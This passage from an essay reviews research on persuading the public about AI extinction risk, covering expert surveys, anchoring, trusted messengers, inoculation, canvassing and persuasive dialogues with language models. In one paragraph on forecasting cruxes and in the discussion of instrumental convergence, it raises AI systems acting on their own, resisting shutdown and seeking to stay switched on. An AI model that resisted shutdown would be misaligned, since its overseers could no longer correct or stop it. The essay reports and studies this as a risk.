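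Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found what looks like a better candidate for a consensus message. Of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, and he recruited some respondents through an AI safety fellowship.

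The most accurate consensus message is probably "most AI researchers in a large survey want more work on safety". It is milder than many campaigners would like, but people can believe it without accepting any particular forecast. Before using it, a campaign should find out what share of researchers the public thinks hold this view. If people already assume that nearly all of them do, there is no underestimate to correct.

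The audience will also hear from experts who disagree. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites experiments in which sceptical material, or news reports that gave sceptics too much space, lowered people's estimate of scientific agreement. Giving both sides equal time misrepresents climate science, but a debate between two eminent AI researchers represents their field fairly well, so campaigners have no good reason to complain about it.

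Communicators who quote individuals have even more freedom to choose a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates also don't all refer to the same event or period. For example, it would be meaningless to average three estimates that circulated in September 2026 and appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown.

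The word "catastrophe" causes a similar problem. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition included losses above $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.

People who ask chatbots about extinction risk from AI may get answers that understate how much researchers disagree. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 extinction question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, so they were probably repeating human estimates to some extent. A reader who consults several chatbots could therefore mistake repetition of the same human opinions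 for independent confirmation.

### When the experts' number is lower than the audience's

Even an accurate number can have the opposite effect from the one a campaigner expects, because people tend to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. People also have good reason to move towards an expert's estimate, since it is more informative than a number on a wheel.

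In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll of Americans, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 11%. Suppose people give an expert's figure a quarter of the weight and their own estimate three-quarters:

new estimate = 0.75 × old estimate + 0.25 × expert estimate

The weight is invented, but the direction of the change does not depend on it:

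| Listener's own estimate | After hearing 5% | After hearing 10% | After hearing 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 11% | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 41.5% |

Hearing the 2023 survey's median of 5% would raise the estimate of a listener who thinks the danger is negligible and lower the estimate of anyone above 5%, including the typical person in that poll. Hearing the survey's mean of 16% would raise the typical person's estimate. Either figure would lower the estimate of someone who expects a catastrophe. Among people who answered Kestin and Soares's survey before a talk on AI extinction at Harvard, the median response was between 40% and 60%.

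An argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts poll. It gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and a commenter suggested that this number had pulled people's estimates down. Nobody has tested that explanation. Chance could also explain the ranking, because the poll had about 500 people and only about 45 read each argument. A test could give some people the 5% figure, others the 10% or 16% figure, and others only the statement that many experts are concerned.

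If the experts know more than the public, someone whose estimate falls from 11% to 9.5% has become better informed, so a message that lowers the audience's estimate hasn't necessarily failed. Campaigners who quote only the mean because the median is too low are manipulating their audience, even though the mean is genuine. They could give both numbers and argue that 5% is too high a risk for a government to ignore. This argument doesn't require anyone to become more frightened. A listener could reasonably reply that a guess by people who have hardly considered the question is a poor basis for a law.

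### Messengers people trust

People judge a speaker on expertise and honesty. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They told some students that an article on atomic submarines was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Articles from trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the advantage had disappeared. Students seemed to remember the argument and lose track of who had made it. A respected messenger can get people to listen to a warning about AI, but the warning still needs an argument that they will find convincing later.

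Messengers from the audience's own side may help persuade people who distrust the usual speakers. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ran a month-long field trial of online video advertisements about climate change in two competitive US congressional districts. The videos featured speakers whom Republicans might identify with, such as the former Republican congressman Bob Inglis. The campaign led to an increase of several percentage points in Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, caused by humans and harmful. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory result because people saw the advertisements in daily life. But the trial tested the whole campaign and had no version with Democratic speakers, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the messengers.

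People trust different professions and institutions, even though AI is not a firmly partisan issue. A retired general might reach voters who would ignore an academic, and a pastor or a union official might reach others. These messengers have to believe what they say. A campaign that recruits only from one party's favourite institutions could help create the partisan split it wants to avoid.

Doctors are a useful model because many people trust them across political lines. They use their medical knowledge to advise patients on vaccines, and have often known those patients for years. In the nuclear debate they had no special knowledge of missiles or diplomacy, so they kept to the medical consequences. In 1962 members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group, described how a nuclear attack on Boston would leave far too few doctors and hospital beds for the injured. They concluded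 that medicine could offer no adequate treatment and that prevention was the only answer. American and Soviet doctors founded an international organisation in 1980, which won the Nobel Peace Prize five years later. It is hard to say how far the doctors changed public opinion, because their campaign coincided with a large peace movement and a dangerous period in the Cold War.

A campaign on AI could divide the subject in the same way. A virologist can judge whether an AI system would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a security engineer can explain how an AI system broke into a company's computers. Each would be credible only on their own step in the argument, so a campaign shouldn't present them as vouching for the conclusion that AI will cause human extinction.

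### Warnings from people who build AI

In September 2026 the most prominent warnings came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, which had 24.1 million views. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting people to think it was. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

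Listeners can interpret a company head's warning about his own product as an admission against interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues found that a convicted criminal was unconvincing when he argued for weaker law enforcement but persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement, which would have made his own life harder. A company head who says his product might kill people seems to be in a similar position, since he risks alarming customers and inviting regulation.

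But the same words can serve as advertising, because a product that could end civilisation sounds impressive and investors may want a share of it. Rules that apply to everyone may also hurt small competitors more than the large companies that helped write them. Baum reported similar suspicions.

One way to judge between the two interpretations is to look at what the speaker gives up by giving the warning. Coxon gave up his job, whereas an executive who asks the whole industry to slow down gives up very little until his own company slows down. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Irving's view that the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own. The test isn't perfect, because someone who resigns may gain attention and a new career, and an executive may sincerely believe that a more reckless rival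 would take his place.

Coxon's account also counts against the marketing theory. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said executives choose moderate words for the press and express more fear in private. A company that used fear to sell its products would have little reason to play it down in public. But outsiders can't check private conversations, and employees' sincerity doesn't show that they are right. People who work together on a technology they consider world-changing may also persuade each other that it is more dangerous than it is.

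There is little evidence about how the public interprets these warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The poll came after both the industry's warnings and a summer of AI incidents, so we can't tell from its timing what the warnings contributed. In dial tests that year, executives' warnings failed with conservatives, so a campaign should not assume that the most famous messenger is the best one. It could show several groups the same warning, attribute it in each group to a different messenger who really holds that view, such as an executive, a former employee or a university researcher, and compare the responses.

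Messengers should disclose their interests. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade also says that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Viewers who know this may give the interviews less weight, but they are also less likely to feel deceived when a critic brings it up.

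## Answering objections and warning of misleading arguments

People who hear a warning about AI, even from someone they trust, will probably hear someone else dismiss it soon afterwards. A campaigner can prepare them for this, reply when it happens, or raise the objection in the original message. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly on climate change and vaccines, where the evidence strongly favours one side.

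### How inoculation works

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation, one of the countermeasures on Baum's list. He modelled it on vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight the real one. He studied beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, because people have no defence ready for a belief they have never heard attacked.

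An inoculation has two parts, a forewarning and a refutation. The forewarning tells people that someone may try to mislead them, which should make them more alert. The refutation states a weakened form of the misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it, so that people have a reply when they meet the full version. A message about AI might say, "You may hear that AI can only do what its programmers tell it to do. In fact, engineers train these systems on examples and often can't predict how they will behave."

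*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports a trial with 2,167 Americans. The researchers used a real petition, with more than 31,000 signatures, which denies that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic warming. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, both before and after reading one of these combinations:

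| What people read | Change in their estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | +0.4 |
| The 97% consensus message | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The consensus message, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The consensus message, a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The consensus message, the general warning, a detailed refutation, then the petition | +12.7 |

The petition cancelled the whole effect of the consensus message. The general warning, which said that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree, preserved about a third of the effect. The detailed refutation raised that share to about two-thirds. It pointed out that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. Both versions helped Republicans as well as Democrats.

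However, the general warning also repeated that scientists agree, and no group read the consensus message twice without a warning, so some of the benefit may have come from repetition. The messages had little effect on people's own beliefs about climate change.

That trial did not measure how long the protection lasted. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) measured this for *Bad News*, an online game that teaches people about manipulation by having them practise it. Players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. This effect lasted at least three months when the researchers tested players regularly, but without regular tests it was no longer significant after two months. If a campaign inoculates people only once, long before a vote, they will therefore probably have little protection by the time they vote.

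Inoculation can also make people suspicious of true claims as well as false ones. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed trials of inoculation games and concluded that players had mostly become more inclined to call any headline false, and had not become better at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Refuting a claim or exposing a technique

Communicators can refute a claim with facts about the topic (a topic rebuttal) or expose the misleading technique behind it (a technique rebuttal). *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* gives an example from World Health Organization advice. If an opponent of vaccines says they should be 100% safe, a communicator can describe how safe they are, or point out that the speaker is demanding the impossible, since no medical product is completely safe. Other common techniques include citing fake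 experts, selecting convenient data and alleging a conspiracy.

Exposing one misleading technique may protect people against many claims. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested this on 392 Americans, using the same climate petition. Before seeing the petition, some participants read about an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians vouched for a brand of cigarettes. The text explained how companies use people who only look like experts, but it didn't mention the petition.

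People who read only the petition estimated that 45% of scientists agreed about climate change. The estimate was 52% among people who read about the advertisement first and 55% among people who read neither. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance. The clearer result was that the petition made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of climate science, but not if they had read about the advertisement first.

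In another experiment by Cook and colleagues, most of the 714 participants read a news article that gave climate scientists and their opponents equal space. The article lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 69% to 64%. An explanation of how such articles mislead kept it at 70%, while the consensus message raised it to 86%. Stating the consensus worked much better than explaining the misleading technique, but AI campaigners have no comparable consensus to state. The explanation also made people trust the dissenting scientists less, which would be harmful in AI, where many dissenters are competent researchers with honest doubts.

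Timing may matter too. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* describes a study in which explaining the misleading technique worked both before and after people saw the misinformation, but factual corrections failed when people saw the misinformation afterwards.

### Replying in a public debate

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) studied what happens when someone who rejects established science speaks in a public discussion. They ran six experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States, five about vaccination against an invented disease and one about climate change. After the denier spoke, either nobody replied or an advocate for science gave a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal or both.

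Schmid and Betsch found that the denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Compared with debates without a topic rebuttal, those with one improved people's attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and their intentions by 0.33. Technique rebuttals improved both by 0.31. Combining the two had no clear extra benefit, so an advocate can prepare whichever suits her. The study found no sign that replies backfired. American conservatives, whom the denier influenced most, also benefited most from a rebuttal, although that analysis was exploratory.

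An advocate's reply usually only limited the damage. In five of the six experiments, audiences were generally less favourable to vaccination or climate action after the debate than before it, even when an advocate took part. Schmid and Betsch therefore advise advocates to attend if the debate will happen anyway, but to stay away if their refusal would cancel it. They measured only immediate effects, and they measured intentions rather than behaviour.

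An AI campaigner can follow the advice to attend debates with sceptics. Refusing in order to prevent a debate is harder to justify, because a sceptic might tell the audience something the campaigner has overlooked.

### Raising the objection first

A two-sided message includes arguments against its own conclusion. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes a 1999 meta-analysis in which Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 studies with 20,111 participants. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that refuted the objections they raised were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that left the objections unanswered were less persuasive and no more credible.

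A campaigner who mentions that dangerous AI may be decades away should also explain why work has to start now. This will probably make the message only slightly more persuasive. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or to mention the other side. The typical difference between two versions of a message was equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. The version that did better on average could still do worse in a particular case, so campaigners can't assume that answering the objection will help.

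### The AI Impacts poll

AI Impacts came across the problem of unanswered objections by accident while polling about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the risk from AI, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the risk again.

In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. This puzzled the pollsters, because people often lowered their estimates after calling an argument fairly compelling. They removed the counterarguments, and in the main round 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

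This fits O'Keefe's finding that unanswered objections weaken a message, but the evidence is limited. Something probably pushed estimates down in the first round, because a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about 1% of the time if people who changed their estimates were equally likely to move in either direction. But the people who saw counterarguments and those who didn't took part in different rounds and weren't randomly assigned. The upward shift in the main round could be chance, since a gap that large would occur about 6% of the time.

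One of the eleven arguments was a control. It claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, although the poll introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was also the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. Perhaps they were rating whether the claim was true rather than whether it showed any danger. Either way, a high rating in such a poll doesn't show that an argument persuaded anyone of the risk.

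People gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included ranges such as "less than 1%", than when they used a slider. They changed their answers more often with the slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and it is a poor basis for choosing between arguments. But it suggests a useful experiment, in which researchers could randomly assign people to read an argument alone, with an objection, or with an objection and a reply. A commenter also proposed adding a reply to each counterargument.

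### Why people reject the extinction statement

Campaigners need to know which objections people hold before they can answer them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, then sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed, who could each give more than one. The last column below is a rough judgement of what kind of claim each reason makes.

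| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Mostly a judgement about priorities |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | A forecast |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | Partly a fact about current AI, partly a forecast |
| Humans will control AI | 9% | Sometimes a factual mistake, sometimes a forecast |
| AI has benefits | 9% | True, but compatible with danger |
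| AI lacks the ability, for example because it isn't conscious | 5% | Partly factual, partly philosophical |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | A guess about why others worry |

The statement's wording may have prompted the most common objection, which was that comparing AI with nuclear war or pandemics is excessive. At least one person who objected to the comparison still thought the risks of AI worth considering. Campaigners may avoid this objection by leaving out the comparison, though Rethink Priorities did not test a version without it. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%), and many respondents named climate change.

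People who said that AI was not yet a threat often seemed to think this settled the matter. Communicators can reply that laws and safety research take years, so waiting for clear danger may leave too little time. One person doubted the threat because Siri could not reliably take dictation. Fewer people would probably give that reason after the incidents of summer 2026.

The clearest factual mistake was the belief that AI can do only what someone has programmed it to do. It is a good target for inoculation, but only about 3% of the whole sample mentioned human control, and not all of them made this mistake, so correcting it would not address most of the opposition. The reasons people give may also not be their real ones, in which case some would keep their opinion even after a convincing answer.

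### When the objection may be right

Communicators who inoculate people against a claim assume that the claim is false. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* defines science denialism as dismissing well-established evidence. Evidence about whether AI will cause extinction is not well established in either direction, so someone who doubts that it will is not a denier in this sense.

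Critics can also use the list of misleading techniques against campaigners. A campaigner who demands proof that an AI system could never cause a catastrophe is asking for the impossible, like a vaccine opponent who demands 100% safety. An open letter about AI may have thousands of signatories but few who have studied the risk. An AI company could also inoculate the public against warnings by telling people in advance that campaigners use frightening stories to raise money.

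The best evidence that informed people can disagree about the risk comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Both groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks in spring 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

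The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public, so the group's estimate did not necessarily fall because the sceptics had persuaded them.

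Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether testers would find that AI systems could operate on their own and resist attempts to shut them down. Even learning that was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

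Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The groups were much closer on the chance of extinction or other severe harm over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned at 40%. Several sceptics considered even a 1% risk of extinction alarmingly high. A campaigner might therefore make more progress with such people by discussing what to do about a small risk than by disputing its size.

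Field is more inclined to blame unfamiliarity. In his survey of 111 AI experts, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

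That correlation was weak (−0.23), and it doesn't show that learning the concept makes experts worry, because people who already worry have more reason to study it. Field also gave the experts a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 people reached that stage. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are a stronger counterexample, since they studied the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their minds. But most of them were forecasters, not AI experts, so some AI researchers may still be sceptical because they haven't heard the arguments.

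Campaigners can decide how to treat an objection by asking whether it can be settled yet. Engineers can already show that AI systems do things nobody programmed, so it is fair to warn people against the claim that these systems do only what they were programmed to do. Nobody can yet show whether society would react in time to a dangerous system, or whether AI deserves more attention than climate change. On such questions, campaigners should state the objection as its supporters would, give their best reply and admit what the reply leaves open. O'Keefe's results suggest that this admission may make them somewhat less persuasive.

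A communicator should not inoculate people against a reasonable objection, because inoculation presents a weakened version of the opposing argument and would misrepresent it. Listeners who later heard the full argument from a competent sceptic could fairly conclude that she had misled them. She can reduce this risk by asking an informed sceptic to check her summary of the objection before she publishes it.

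## Persuasion by conversation

A campaigner writing a leaflet has to guess what its readers doubt. The Americans who told Rethink Priorities why they disagreed with the extinction statement gave many different reasons, and no single reply would have answered most of them. In a conversation, the campaigner can ask what the person doubts, answer that doubt, and give them time to think about the answer. However, she can reach only one person at a time this way.

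### Motivational interviewing

The psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way of talking to people with drinking problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. People who feel pushed tend to defend what they already do, so the counsellor tries to draw out their own reasons for changing. With a parent who is unsure about vaccines, a session goes roughly like this:

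1. The counsellor asks an open question, such as what the parent has heard about the vaccines.
2. She repeats the answer in her own words to check that she has understood it, and acknowledges the motive behind it, which is usually to protect the child.
3. She asks whether the parent would like some information, and gives only what is relevant to the worry.
4. She asks what the parent makes of it and leaves the decision to them.

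*The AIMS approach*, a paper about conversations between health workers and patients, contrasts this method with "data dumping", which some researchers think makes hesitant parents more hesitant.

Arnaud Gagneur, a paediatrician in Quebec, used the method in maternity wards. *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) describes offering mothers a single session a day or two after the birth. At seven months, vaccination coverage was about 7 percentage points higher among their babies than in a comparison group, and a follow-up study still found an advantage at age two.

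The study was not randomised, however. According to a review, *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, it compared 1,140 babies with 1,343 whose mothers had not consented or whom the researchers had screened out. Mothers who refuse to talk about vaccines may be less likely to vaccinate anyway, so the session may have caused only part of the difference. *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019) found that mothers in several Quebec hospitals were more willing to vaccinate after a session than before it, but there was no control group. The best evidence that the method works comes from France, where a randomised trial found that the interviews reduced mothers' hesitancy (Verger, Cogordan and colleagues, 2023, *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*).

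Motivational interviewing about AI suits people who have a choice to make, such as an engineer deciding whether to accept a job at an AI company or a legislator undecided about a bill. Few other people face a decision about AI, and there are no routine appointments to discuss it, whereas a new mother has to decide about vaccines within weeks and already has a nurse at her bedside. The method also requires the counsellor to accept the person's answer, so a campaigner who asks what someone thinks and then argues until they agree is not using it.

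### The empathetic refutational interview

Motivational interviewing gives the counsellor little guidance on what to do when a patient believes something false. Dawn Holford, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues designed the empathetic refutational interview for this situation. The doctor first finds out what the patient believes and the fear or value behind it. She then affirms whatever is reasonable in that fear or value, corrects the false belief, and explains the benefits of vaccination.

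Suppose someone says that no serious researcher thinks AI could cause human extinction, and it turns out he is afraid of being taken in by a doomsday cult. A campaigner could agree that many people have predicted the end of the world and all have been wrong so far. She could then tell him that about half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. That corrects his mistake about what researchers think, but he may still conclude that they are wrong.

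In their first experiments, Holford and her colleagues asked people in Britain to react to written exchanges with a doctor. Participants generally responded better when the doctor affirmed their concern before correcting them. In a real conversation, the doctor has to recognise a misconception and answer it on the spot, which takes training. Researchers have since tried the method on patients in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) and tested short courses for clinicians in *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* (Holford, Anderson and colleagues, 2026).

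### Deep canvassing

Political canvassers usually recite a short script and move on. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American general elections and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. Deep canvassing, which the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed, takes about ten minutes per voter. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion without judging it, then asks about a time when someone treated the voter badly for being different. The canvasser may tell a similar story. The voter then considers whether that experience bears on the issue and says whether their opinion has changed.

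The first famous study of the method was fraudulent. In 2014 *Science* published a paper claiming that short conversations had lasting effects on opinions about gay marriage. The journal retracted the paper after its first author admitted to falsifying details, as Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts. Broockman and Kalla helped expose the problem when they tried to build on the study. They then ran a genuine trial, which they reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016).

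Canvassers visited 501 voters in Miami and talked either about prejudice against transgender people or about recycling. The conversations about prejudice reduced it for at least three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had heard arguments against the law. One in ten voters changed their attitudes, according to PBS's *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* (2016). Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes* reports that canvassers who were not transgender did as well as those who were, so the voter's own thinking may matter more than who the canvasser is.

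Later results were more modest. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more field experiments, with nearly 7,000 voters, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. Conversations that included an exchange of stories changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, while those that contained only arguments had no detectable effect.

That last finding is bad news for AI campaigners, because the case for extinction risk is mainly an argument. Most people can remember being judged for being different, but nobody has encountered an AI more capable than humanity. The nearest equivalent might be a time when a company or official put the voter in danger without asking. Such a memory could help the voter see why some people object to a few companies taking risks on everyone's behalf, but it would not show that AI is dangerous.

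Deep canvassing is also expensive. As a rough illustration, suppose a canvasser costs $40 an hour, including training and travel, and completes two conversations an hour. Each conversation then costs $20, and if one voter in ten changes their mind, each changed mind costs $200. Talking to 100,000 voters would take 50,000 hours. A campaign could justify this in a close local vote or for a small group of influential people, but hardly for a whole country.

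### Dialogues with AI models

A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once and recall far more facts than a canvasser can. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with Americans who believed in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model then replied to that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic.

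In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group on a scale from 0 to 100 (*d* = 1.15). In the second, it fell 12.3 points more (*d* = 0.79). These effects are very large for this field. Belief had not rebounded significantly after ten days or two months. Most participants still leaned towards the theory, though. In the first experiment, 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale.

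Those figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, Phelan explains that the rules for excluding participants differed between the paper and the analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, whose belief still fell by about 20% of its starting level. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

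The dialogues seem to persuade mainly through facts. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people that compared eight versions of the dialogue. The effect persisted in most versions but largely disappeared when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people, the dialogue also worked when participants thought they were talking to a person. The model answered the evidence each person had just given, while a doctor who recites a standard list of facts may never mention what worries the parent. This may be why the importance of facts here seems to contradict the vaccine researchers who warn against piling them up.

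A trial on climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk because it included people who accepted the problem but had doubts about acting on it. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people stated their main reservation. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed (10%) and worrying about the economic cost of climate policies (8%). One group discussed their reservation with a language model. The others discussed an unrelated topic, and some of them then read about the scientific consensus.

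The dialogue made people less convinced of their reservation, whereas the consensus message had no significant effect on it. This is unsurprising for people who feel overwhelmed, since being told that scientists agree doesn't make a problem more manageable. Both approaches improved general attitudes to climate action, but the dialogue improved them more, especially willingness to make sacrifices. It also worked on Republicans, though less well than on others. After a month, roughly 35% to 40% of the effect remained.

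AI risk would probably be harder for a model to argue about than conspiracy theories or climate change. People have spent decades collecting evidence against the best-known conspiracy theories, and climate scientists can answer the claim that climate change has natural causes. Many reservations about AI risk are forecasts or judgements about priorities, which facts can inform but not settle.

### When reflection alone changes beliefs

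A chatbot can question people about their beliefs instead of arguing with them. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, borrowed from street epistemology, in which a questioner asks people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that method is. They sampled 2,036 Americans, and those who took part in the tasks had rated a statement at 6 or more out of 10. Some discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and doubts but offered no facts. Others wrote down their reasons for believing it, or their reservations, without a chatbot.

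All three tasks weakened belief in the conspiracy theory, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. People who wrote about their reservations also became less sure of ordinary statements about food, such as that spicy dishes are good for the metabolism. If reflection has this effect, it makes people less certain in general, whether or not they were right. A campaigner might use it to weaken a sceptic's confidence that AI is safe, but a sceptic could also use it to make a worried person less sure that AI is dangerous.

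But the tasks may have had less effect than they appeared to. Meyer and colleagues compared answers before and after the tasks, without a control group, and selected people who had given a high rating. Some of those ratings will have been high by chance, so a second rating would tend to be lower even without the tasks. This effect, called regression to the mean, would apply to beliefs about food and conspiracies alike. The people with the strongest tendency to see conspiracies, and those who cared most about being accurate, did not change significantly.

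### Getting people to sign and give

These dialogues were all meant to change opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI models could get people to act. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments and assigned each to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. The models talked to each participant for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website.

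In the first experiment, people who had a persuasive conversation with a model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than people who discussed a neutral topic with one. They also gave the petition's sponsor about 8 pence more of a small bonus payment. In the second experiment, the difference in signing was 19.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the conversations' effects on opinions and their effects on petition signing. In the second experiment, when the models concentrated on information about the issue, they were among the most successful at changing opinions but the least successful at getting signatures (+16.2 points). They got more signatures when they helped people plan when and how they would act (+21.2), and the most when they could combine all the strategies (+23.7). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the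 petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

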